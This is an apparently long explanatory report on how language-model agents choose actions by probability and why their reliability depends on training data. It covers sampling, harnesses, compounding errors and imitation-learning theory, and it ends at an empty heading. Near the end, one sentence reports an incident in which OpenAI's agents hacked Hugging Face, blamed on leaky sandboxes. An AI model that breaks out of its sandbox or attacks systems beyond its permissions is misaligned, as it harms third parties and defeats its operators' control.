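# How language-model agents choose actions by probability, and why their reliability depends on training data

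## How a language-model agent picks its next action

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A language-model agent is a large language model running in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes text, and the software treats part of that text as an order to do something, such as send an email, run a command or issue a refund, then returns the result to the model as more text. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as systems that receive input in natural language, reason to make decisions, and act on their environment to achieve specific goals. Programmers use them for coding, companies use them for customer service, and the survey lists uses in medicine, logistics and finance.

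An agent's text has consequences that a chatbot's usually lacks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, describes a support agent that receives the same customer message several times. It asks a clarifying question on one run, checks the account first on another, and recommends passing the case to a human on a third. These are different events for the business, but the agent produces them all in the same way, by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text according to probability. An agent's reliability therefore depends on those probabilities and on what shaped them.

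### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive as input at this step. The context holds general instructions, a description of each available tool and its arguments, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory, and the user's request. The system converts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers.

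The model then generates its output one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. The output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is an action written as structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the tool is `shell` and the argument is the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness reads the tool's name and arguments from this text, runs the command, and appends the file's contents to the context. Then it queries the model again with the longer context. A single turn can include hundreds of these rounds.

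Hydari and Iqbal write one round as S → Y → A → O → S′. The model generates text Y from the state S, the parser turns Y into an action A, the environment returns an observation O, and the harness updates the state to S′. Only the first step involves the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says "the model never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise describes the application executing what the model requests.

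Because of that division, the message about folders and permissions in Codex's context only describes the sandbox, the restricted area in which shell commands run. The message makes some commands more probable and others less so, but software enforces the sandbox's limits and stops a forbidden command however probable it was. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

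The context also has a maximum length. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, and later actions then depend on that list.

In early designs such as ReAct (2022), the model wrote its reasoning and actions as free text, and researchers often tested these designs with only a search tool. Production systems now usually use structured tool calls.

Because a tool call is text, it can come out wrong. Suppose that a weather tool requires a location and the model writes this:

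`{"name": "get_weather", "input": {"unit": "celsius"}}`

If an agent calls a tool without a required parameter, such as a location, the software has nothing to look up. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle tool calls* offers one remedy, which is to return an error message in place of the tool's result, such as "Error: Missing required 'location' parameter". The message becomes part of the context and makes a corrected call more probable. According to the guide, Claude models retry two or three times before apologising to the user.

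Other harnesses are stricter. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of small games, publishes a reference agent whose model must answer with exactly one valid action name. An empty answer or an added comment raises an error and ends the game. ARC Prize suggests fixes such as picking out the first word that looks like an action, repeating the previous action, or taking a random valid one. With the random fallback, the agent takes an action that the model never wrote, so the parser also affects how the agent behaves.

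The rate of malformed tool calls varies widely by model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, dropped an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, from an experiment because more than 15% of its tool-call responses were malformed. The problem has become rarer, but Claude Opus 5 can still occasionally write a tool call as plain text when its reasoning is switched off, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Constrained decoding addresses formatting errors by blocking, at each step, every token that would break a given format. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes a call's arguments fit the tool's declared format.

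### From scores to a choice

At each step, the model gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the network condenses the context into a list of numbers, the vector h, and holds a learned vector wᵢ for each token i. The token's score is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a learned constant. The score is large when wᵢ and h point the same way. The token vectors stay fixed after training, but h changes with the context, so the same token can score high in one situation and low in another.

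The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

A simplified example is a support agent with three possible actions, each named by a single token. The model gives a score of 4 to looking up the order, 2 to asking the customer a question, and 0 to issuing a refund. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 63, gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential, which widens the gaps between the scores.

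| Action | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 4 | 67% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Ask a question | 2 | 24% | 12% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Issue a refund | 0 | 9% | 1.6% | 0.03% | 0% |

To sample, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.867 selects the lookup, one between 0.867 and 0.984 selects the question, and anything higher selects the refund. Greedy choice skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. In practice, "temperature 0" usually means greedy choice. With a literal zero, the formula would divide by zero, so most software treats the setting as a special case, as Hydari and Iqbal explain.

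Lowering the temperature favours the actions the model already ranks highest, whether or not they are right, because the formula has no term for correctness. The odds between two actions are exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so halving the temperature squares them. In this example, the odds of the lookup over the question rise from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1. This helps if the lookup is the right action. But if the customer has two open orders and the agent should ask which one they mean, the same change cuts the chance of the right action from 12% to under 2%, and greedy choice reduces it to zero.

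Softmax also never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that at any temperature above zero, each of some 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary keeps a positive probability, and the improbable ones together typically hold a few percent. In the example, an unwarranted refund has a probability of 0.03% at temperature 0.5, so an agent that faced this decision 10,000 times would issue about three such refunds, and the chance of at least one is about 96%.

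Developers can exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. All other tokens get a probability of exactly zero. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, the refund in the example is excluded. But both methods select tokens by probability rank, regardless of whether the agent is allowed to take the action. In a different conversation, where an angry customer has demanded money back five times, the refund may score as high as the question and stay in the set. Greedy choice has the same limit, since it takes a forbidden action whenever that action scores highest.

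Sampling is nevertheless the normal way to run a deployed model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) lists default temperatures of 0.6 for one of Meta's Llama models, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a popular program for running models on one's own computer), and 1.0 for the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers cannot always change these settings. Anthropic's interface rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. Even with greedy choice, two runs can differ because of rounding and hardware, according to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026).

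### From tokens to actions

Actions rarely fit into one token. The probability of a particular tool call, as an exact string, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that "move left" and "move right" share their first token, so that token's score doesn't indicate the direction. If "move" has a probability of 90%, and "left" has a probability of 70% after "move", the action "move left" has a probability of 63%. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on agents under fixed rules, states that only the complete sequence, including the mark that ends it, gives an action's probability.

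Token probabilities multiply, so a call of twenty tokens, each at 99%, has a probability of only 82% as an exact string. But many different strings can amount to the same action. For example, searches for "Alice" and "alice" return the same record if the database ignores capitals. The probability that matters to the user is therefore the sum over every string that the software would treat as the same action, which can be much higher than the probability of any one string.

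Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 runs. The temperature was 1.0, and the simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments only 0.69. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Yet the variation in arguments showed no significant relation to whether a run succeeded, and Yagubyan judges most of it to be harmless rewording. The tasks were short and the rubric was fairly lenient about phrasing, so this result would not carry over to a task like a bank transfer, where changing one digit in an argument changes the action.

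The effect of temperature is also harder to calculate when actions have several tokens, because temperature applies to each token separately. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, warns that the probability of a multi-token choice cannot be rescaled as a whole. Greedy choice can even miss the most probable action. Suppose that a support agent's call begins with "refund" at 60% or "escalate" at 40%, and that "refund" continues with "full" at 51% or "partial" at 49%. The full refund then has a probability of about 31%, the partial refund 29%, and escalation 40%. Greedy choice takes "refund" and then "full", even though escalation is more probable than a full refund. The table above is exact for one-token actions and a good guide to the general tendency for longer ones.

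Most current agents write some reasoning before they act, and that text changes the odds of each action. Once the context contains a sentence like "the order has already shipped, so I should check the tracking", a tracking lookup becomes nearly certain. Gu and colleagues avoided measuring probabilities after the reasoning because the reasoning may already have settled the choice. An action's real probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. If 70% of the possible reasoning texts lead to a lookup 98% of the time, and the other 30% lead to one 5% of the time, the overall probability of a lookup is about 70%. Someone who measures the probability only at the tool call will usually see near-certainty and may wrongly conclude that the agent's choices hardly vary. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024)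 found in its own calculations that the reasoning tokens contributed far more than the action tokens to the log-probability of the whole output.

A trajectory is the record of the actions and observations in one run. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) expresses a trajectory's probability as the product of the probabilities of its steps. Each step's probability is the probability of the action given the history so far, multiplied by the probability of the environment's response. The rule that assigns probabilities to actions is the agent's policy. The paper treats the policy as a property of the model and harness together, because the harness determines how much of the history the model receives.

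An agent's success rate doesn't fully describe what it is likely to do, because agents with different policies can succeed equally often. Fujikawa and colleagues compared eleven models that all succeeded at one household task in a text-based simulation, and found that some took a short route while others wandered.

### What training does to the probabilities

Training sets the scores. Plaat and colleagues describe a typical pipeline of several phases, which this report simplifies to pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning.

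In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability and the others get less. The model's probabilities come to reflect what tends to follow what in the text. If programmers in that text usually list a folder's contents after entering it, the model will give the listing command a high probability at that point. Common mistakes also get high probabilities, because the model is trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was correct.

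Fine-tuning on examples applies the same adjustment to a much smaller, deliberately chosen collection of answers or whole trajectories that the developer wants the model to imitate. Every token of a demonstrated action becomes more probable in similar contexts, which is how a model that only continues text comes to produce well-formed tool calls. Mistaken demonstrations become more probable in the same way as good ones. Yagubyan suggests that fine-tuning also explains why agents repeat their tools more consistently than their arguments, because demonstrations of one kind of task tend to share a sequence of tools while the names, dates and search terms differ. That guess is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

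In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of demonstrations. It samples actions on a task, a program or a person scores the outcome, and training makes the actions from well-scored attempts more probable and those from poorly scored attempts less probable. Because the score depends on results, the model can learn actions that no demonstration contained. But the score doesn't identify which parts of an action helped. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) observes that the reward arrives only after a complete action, and that code that earns a reward may still contain useless or harmful lines. If training credits every token equally, those lines become more probable along with the rest. The model also receives no reward for actions it never samples.

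Anthropic's tools for Claude illustrate the effect of further training. The company publishes definitions for a few common tools, such as a shell and a text editor, and reports that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use exactly these definitions. According to Anthropic, Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Anthropic gives no figures for the difference, but a difference in this direction is expected, because the scores are best where the training examples resemble the current situation.

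The later stages of training often concentrate probability on fewer options, sometimes when this is undesirable. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, with each digit equally likely, and read the models' probabilities directly. The pretrained version of one open model, OLMo 3, came fairly close to equal probabilities, with no digit above 14%. The version after further training put 69% on the digit 3. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* traces this kind of bias toward particular numbers to instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on examples.

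In a companion test, Gu and colleagues asked three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol that must inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who studied an even patrol and then struck the least-guarded server would succeed 75% of the time. The same attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the models' patrols over 1,024 separate calls. The prompt stated the required probabilities explicitly, but the models' token probabilities did not match them.

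### Repeated runs and three kinds of fault

Since an agent's actions vary, one successful run is weak evidence of reliability. Researchers run the same task several times and report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, introduced pass^k because a company that serves thousands of customers needs every conversation to go well. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task has a pass@5 of over 99.9% (1 − 0.2⁵) but a pass^5 of about 33% (0.8⁵). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a program that proposes several solutions, and pass^k where users expect the same quality each time.

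With few trials, raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. *τ-bench* instead considers every way of choosing k of the trials and calculates the share that contain only successes. Eight successes in ten trials give an estimate for pass^5 of 56 / 252, or 22%.

Both measures are averages over tasks, so they can differ between agents with the same overall success rate. Two agents might each succeed in 80% of all attempts. If one has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^5 is 33%. If the other always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 80%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, distinguishes such agents by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. The ratio is 0.41 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

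The problem with the agent with the ratio of 0.41 is that its behavior varies between runs. Its probability is spread over actions that work and actions that don't, so a user who repeats a request may get a different outcome. Some of the spread is harmless, like the rewordings in Yagubyan's data. Lowering the temperature narrows the spread.

An agent errs consistently when the model gives most of the probability to a wrong action. For example, the support agent might always look up the order when it should ask a question. Running the task again produces the same mistake, and lowering the temperature makes it more likely. Such an agent still scores well on measures of consistency. Correcting the error requires changing how the model ranks the actions, through training or better information in the context.

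An agent that looks consistent and correct can still take a forbidden action on rare occasions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists typical failures in customer service, including wrong information, broken company rules and unfinished transactions. A broken rule can do serious damage even if it happens only once in thousands of runs. If the probability of an unwarranted refund is one in 3,000 per run, a tester who runs the agent 100 times has a 97% chance of never seeing one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 3,000, the tester would need about 9,000 runs without an unwarranted refund, all in situations like those the agent will face in use.

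## The view that choosing by probability is the basic flaw

Some researchers hold that better data and instructions will never make a language-model agent reliable, because it produces its actions token by token. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a small chance of error at each token accumulates over a long output. Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argue that a model does too little computation for many of the tasks people give it.

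### How small errors multiply

LeCun made his argument in March 2023, in his opening statement at NYU's debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). He also posted it as a thread, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. All possible token sequences form a branching tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays inside, so:

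P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1% and n = 100, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With n = 1,000, it is 0.004%. The same formula applies to an agent's actions if e is the chance of a bad action.

LeCun grants that training can reduce the per-step error rate, e. But halving e only doubles the number of steps an agent can take at the same success rate. An agent with a 0.5% error rate completes 200 steps 37% of the time, the same as an agent with a 1% error rate over 100 steps. To complete 1,000 steps 90% of the time, an agent would need an error rate of about one in 9,500. Sampling also keeps e above zero. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

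The formula assumes that an answer that leaves the correct tree never returns to it. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes the best defence of this assumption, by a commenter called Razied. In training, a model predicts text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it partly wrote itself. Suppose a model analysing a chess game writes that White has taken the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain this kind of mistake, so the model has few examples of what should follow it. Its next sentences fit the false position, which takes the text further from the training data. Razied compares this to behaviour cloning, in which an agent learns only by imitating an expert and never sees how the expert would recover from the agent's mistakes.

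More recent papers describe the same mechanism. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) says that a wrong token changes the probabilities of all later tokens from what they would have been after a correct one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) adds that the model cannot itself undo an early error. An older paper, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), found that the models it tested predicted the last digit of an answer better when they were given the correct earlier digits. It suggests that a model may follow wrong digits with more wrong digits because the text so far makes them probable.

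LeCun showed the formula again at an NYU seminar on 10 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide now included the words "assuming independence of errors". In 2026 he has focused more on a different complaint, that agents act without predicting what their actions will do. In April he called this "a very bad way to produce an action", as Brown University reported in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

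LeCun's proposed redesign centres on a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from a possible action. The system uses this model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, then scores the result by its distance from the goal. Further terms, which LeCun calls guardrail objectives, penalise unsafe states at any point in the sequence. The system searches for the sequence with the best total score. A support agent of this kind would predict the state of the customer's account after a refund before issuing one. If its predictions and scoring were accurate, it would reject an unwarranted refund no matter how often similar conversations had ended in refunds.

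In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that a "pure" language model does no such search. He accepts that a system searches if the model writes many candidates and a second network picks the best, but he doesn't count that system as a pure language model. Many agents in use aren't pure in this sense either, so his criticism applies to them less directly.

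### A limit on computation

LeCun's Harvard lecture also objected that a language model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. Sikka and Sikka (2025) base a theorem on a similar observation in *Hallucination Stations*. By their account, a model that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs roughly N² · d operations whatever the tokens mean. When they tested a small Llama model on 17-token prompts, it performed 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed a quadratic equation.

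The Sikkas combine this with the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. It states that with enough extra time, a computer can solve some problems that no program can solve within the original time limit. The Sikkas conclude that if a prompt contains a task that needs more steps than the model performs, such as n³ steps for an input of size n, the model or an agent built on it will "unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a lucky correct answer as a hallucination, because the model didn't carry out the task.

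The Sikkas argue that a second agent can't catch the error either. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If one agent proposes a route through 20 cities, a second agent without shortcuts must compare it with all 19!/2 possible routes, or about 61 quadrillion, to confirm that none is shorter. The Sikkas see the same difficulty in scheduling airline crews and verifying software.

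Reasoning models compute more because they write out long intermediate working before they answer, but the Sikkas doubt that this lets them escape the limit, for two reasons. Each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step of the working may need more computation than that operation can perform. The number of tokens allowed for reasoning is also far too small for many tasks. The Sikkas offer this as intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up* reprints a less tentative remark about agents that Vishal Sikka made to Wired: "There is no way they can be reliable."

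### Errors that an agent can repair

Nobody disputes LeCun's algebra. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists what it assumes: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

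Repairing errors makes the largest difference to an agent's reliability. If an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those errors, the rate of lasting errors is 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37% to 90%. An agent has more opportunities to repair errors than a model that writes a single answer, because the harness returns the result of each action, including any error message.

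The success rate still falls exponentially, though, and is back to 37% at 1,000 steps. It stops falling only if errors stay repairable for the rest of the run. Miranda suggests modelling this as a process with two states, on course and off course. Suppose an agent on course has a 1% chance of going off at each step, and an agent off course has a 10% chance of getting back. The share of runs on course settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and is the same after 10,000 steps as after 100.

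Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. For these, LeCun's formula holds if e is the rate of irreparable errors. If that rate is one in 10,000 actions, an agent has a 99% chance of getting through 100 actions without an irreparable error, but a 37% chance of getting through 10,000.

It is also unclear which errors e counts. By LeCun's definition, a token leaves the tree of correct answers only if no continuation can still make the answer correct. A wrong sum in the working doesn't count if the model can still point out the mistake and redo the sum. Errors are then irreparable by definition, but e is much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, and there is no evidence for the illustrative 1%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) takes up a related objection, made by the writer Gwern in 2023, that models already revise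 wrong answers partway through, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

The formula is also too pessimistic if it treats one answer as the only right one. LeCun's tree has many correct branches, so a harmless rewording isn't an error. Razied tried to rescue the argument without counting errors at all. If a model's probabilities q differ from the probabilities p of human writing, then a long sampled text is less probable under p than typical human text, by a factor of about exp(−nτ), where

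τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

D measures how far the two distributions differ, and H measures how unpredictable each one is. If τ is positive, outputs do become exponentially less like the training text as they get longer. But low temperatures can make τ negative, because they make the output more predictable than human writing. As the forum post's author replied, an improbable text can still be sensible, which is what a user needs.

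Independence is harder to judge, because dependence between errors can help or hurt. With an average of one error per 100-step run, independent errors leave 37% of runs without errors. If the same number of errors came in clusters of ten, 90% of runs would have none, but the rest would be much harder to recover, as one would expect from Razied's chess example.

Arbuzov and colleagues attack the assumption of a constant rate. They cite evidence that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and treat these "key" tokens as the main source of serious errors. With k key tokens, their formula is:

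P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Unequal error rates alone don't raise the success rate. If 10 tokens in 100 have an error rate of 10% and the rest have none, the average is still 1% and the success rate is 35%, slightly worse than before. The improvement comes from the further hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n. If a text of 1,000 tokens had only 20 key tokens, its success rate would be 12% instead of 0.004%. This hypothesis is the weak part of the paper, because if key tokens stayed at 9% of the text, k would grow in proportion to n and the decay would be exponential again. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their model shows that the decay could be slower than LeCun's formula implies, but how fast agents fail on long tasks has to be measured.

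### One token or a whole run

The Sikkas' theorem has a more basic problem. In yonkeltron's thread *Hallucination Stations* on the programmers' forum Lobsters, a user called hwayne objects that the proof confuses the work a model does for one token with the work it does for its whole output. A processor also does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, but it can sort a long list by running for more cycles. If a model performs N² · d operations for each token and writes N tokens, it performs N³ · d operations in total, which is enough for a task of n³ steps.

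Results in complexity theory support this objection. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that intermediate tokens let transformers, the type of network behind these models, solve problems they couldn't otherwise solve. If the number of these tokens can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that with no limit on the tokens, transformers can simulate any computer program. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that such proofs don't show that training will find a network that uses the extra steps well.

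Many of these proofs also allow a different transformer for each input length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that one fixed transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with intermediate steps. They also prove that an agent can carry out any computation if it combines such transformers with a memory, simple tools and a loop. So the Sikkas are right that a single model has limits, but wrong to extend their theorem to agents. They concede in their discussion that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they point to composite systems as a remedy.

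The Sikkas' point about token budgets holds, since no model could write out 61 quadrillion routes. But a conventional program that checked a billion routes per second would need almost two years, so brute force is a poor method for any machine. The Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method from 1962, solves a 20-city problem in roughly 400 million steps, and an agent with a shell can write and run a program that uses it. Another of the Sikkas' examples, multiplying matrices, doesn't exceed their limit. A prompt containing two n-by-n matrices has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, so the n³ steps of the schoolbook method are fewer than N².

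hwayne also accuses the Sikkas of confusing the difficulty of solving a problem with that of checking the solution. This is only partly fair. Confirming that a route is the shortest really is hard, but confirming that it visits all 20 cities and stays under 1,000 kilometres takes 20 additions. Many of the checks that a business needs are of this easier sort, and ordinary software can do them.

### The part that chance plays

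Neither argument depends on random choice. The Sikkas' limit applies equally under greedy choice, because the model performs the same number of operations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a related result that also holds under greedy choice. For any set of language models that a computer could list one by one, it constructs a computable function that every model in the set gets wrong somewhere. LeCun's e also stays above zero under greedy choice, because the highest-scoring action is sometimes wrong.

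Qiao and colleagues found one way that sampling could cause more errors on long inputs. As the input grows, the effect of changing one token on a fixed transformer's scores shrinks towards zero. In arithmetic, one changed digit can change the answer, so on very long inputs the right token may score only slightly higher than the wrong one. Greedy choice would still pick the right token, but sampling would often miss it. The proof concerns inputs of unlimited length and doesn't establish that this small difference becomes a problem at the lengths agents handle today.

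World models accumulate errors too. LeCun's new design, H-JEPA, stacks several world models so that the upper ones predict further ahead in less detail. According to the paper, as reported by the Chinese outlet 字母榜 in *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026), the design uses several levels because a single-level model has to predict many small steps on a long task, and its errors add up. Replacing token prediction with a world model therefore doesn't remove the problem described by LeCun's formula, although planning in fewer, larger steps may reduce it.

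LeCun doesn't think harm from today's agents is inevitable. Asked about recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, he called them "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He was blaming the software around the model, which is compatible with his view that the model itself will keep making mistakes.

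Razied blames the drift in the chess example on training by pure imitation, not on token-by-token generation. He writes that a model would stay coherent for a long time if its training data contained enough of its own mistakes and their corrections. In 2023 he thought such a dataset was unlikely ever to exist, because it would have to be many times larger than the internet.

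## The view that training data sets the limit

Razied's point about the missing dataset of mistakes and their corrections is one case of a broader view that an agent is only as reliable as the examples it learned from. On this view, an agent that keeps choosing badly learned from the wrong examples or too few of them.

Training examples can have little relevance to the agent's task, or they can be unreliable, meaning that they show the task done wrong. Suppose a company trains its support agent on 10,000 transcripts about late deliveries, and a customer then writes about a double charge. Even if staff handled every late delivery correctly, the transcripts have little relevance to double charges. Now suppose the transcripts are about double charges, but staff refunded the wrong order in a tenth of them. An agent that imitates these transcripts well will also refund the wrong order about a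 tenth of the time. Most of the theory is about relevance, which is harder to judge than it looks.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out what this means for a learner that copies an expert. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert gets into. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. If J is the expected total cost, then:

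J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be only εT. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1, while the bound is 10. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises εT to 0.2 and the bound to 40.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains intuitively why the bound grows with the square of T. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner never gets back on track, all T − t + 1 steps from there to the end count as mistakes. Multiplying that count by its probability and summing over every t gives about 4.9 expected mistakes in the example, roughly half the bound. An agent that recovers quickly will stay far below the bound, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction task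 in which the expected number of mistakes does grow with the square of T when ε is small.

An agent's developer most needs to know which data ε was measured on. Suppose the support agent refunds the wrong order and the customer writes back, confused. Expert staff rarely refund the wrong order, so their transcripts contain few such replies. A developer who tests the agent on other expert transcripts could measure an error rate of 0.1% and never find out how the agent responds to the confused customer.

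Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer first trains a learner on the expert's demonstrations, then lets the learner act and records the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labeled situations to the earlier data, trains a new learner on everything, and repeats the process. In the researchers' tests, which included steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

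The bound on the extra cost for a learner trained this way is roughly uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. If the expert can always keep the added cost to 3 and ε is still 0.001, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most about 0.3. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, more data about recovering can't help, and u is close to T, so the bound again grows with the square of T.

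DAgger also makes Razied's dataset easier to build, because the expert only has to correct mistakes that the current learner makes. But the expert has to be available to label them, which is a lot of work if each run has hundreds of steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the dependence on length can disappear even without such labels. They studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, the same training objective that language models use. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most:

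8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and n is the number of demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the length of the task. If a task is scored once, as a success or a failure, R is 1. With a million possible policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations then keep the shortfall under one percentage point for a task of any length.

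This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both are in the same situations, so Foster and colleagues could bound the chance of any departure during a run. Their bound depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. The older analysis starts from an average error rate per step and multiplies it by the length of the task. The improvement depends on the logarithmic loss, because training that only counts wrong actions doesn't give the same guarantee.

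The result requires that the same network choose the action at every step and that it be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. If each step has its own reward, R grows with T and so does the shortfall. If the expert's choices also vary, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². If the network can only approximate the expert, the remaining mismatch can again multiply with the length of the task. Human staff vary in their choices, and no network copies them exactly, so language-model agents are probably closer to these harder cases than to the easy one.

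In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer tasks didn't noticeably hurt the learner in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but its shortfall grew with length in a text task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the more complex policy that longer strings require. They also prove that DAgger-style labelling doesn't beat plain imitation in every problem of the kind they study, though it can help a great deal in some, such as one where the expert's first choice is hard to copy but easy to correct a step later.

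### Causes missing from the record

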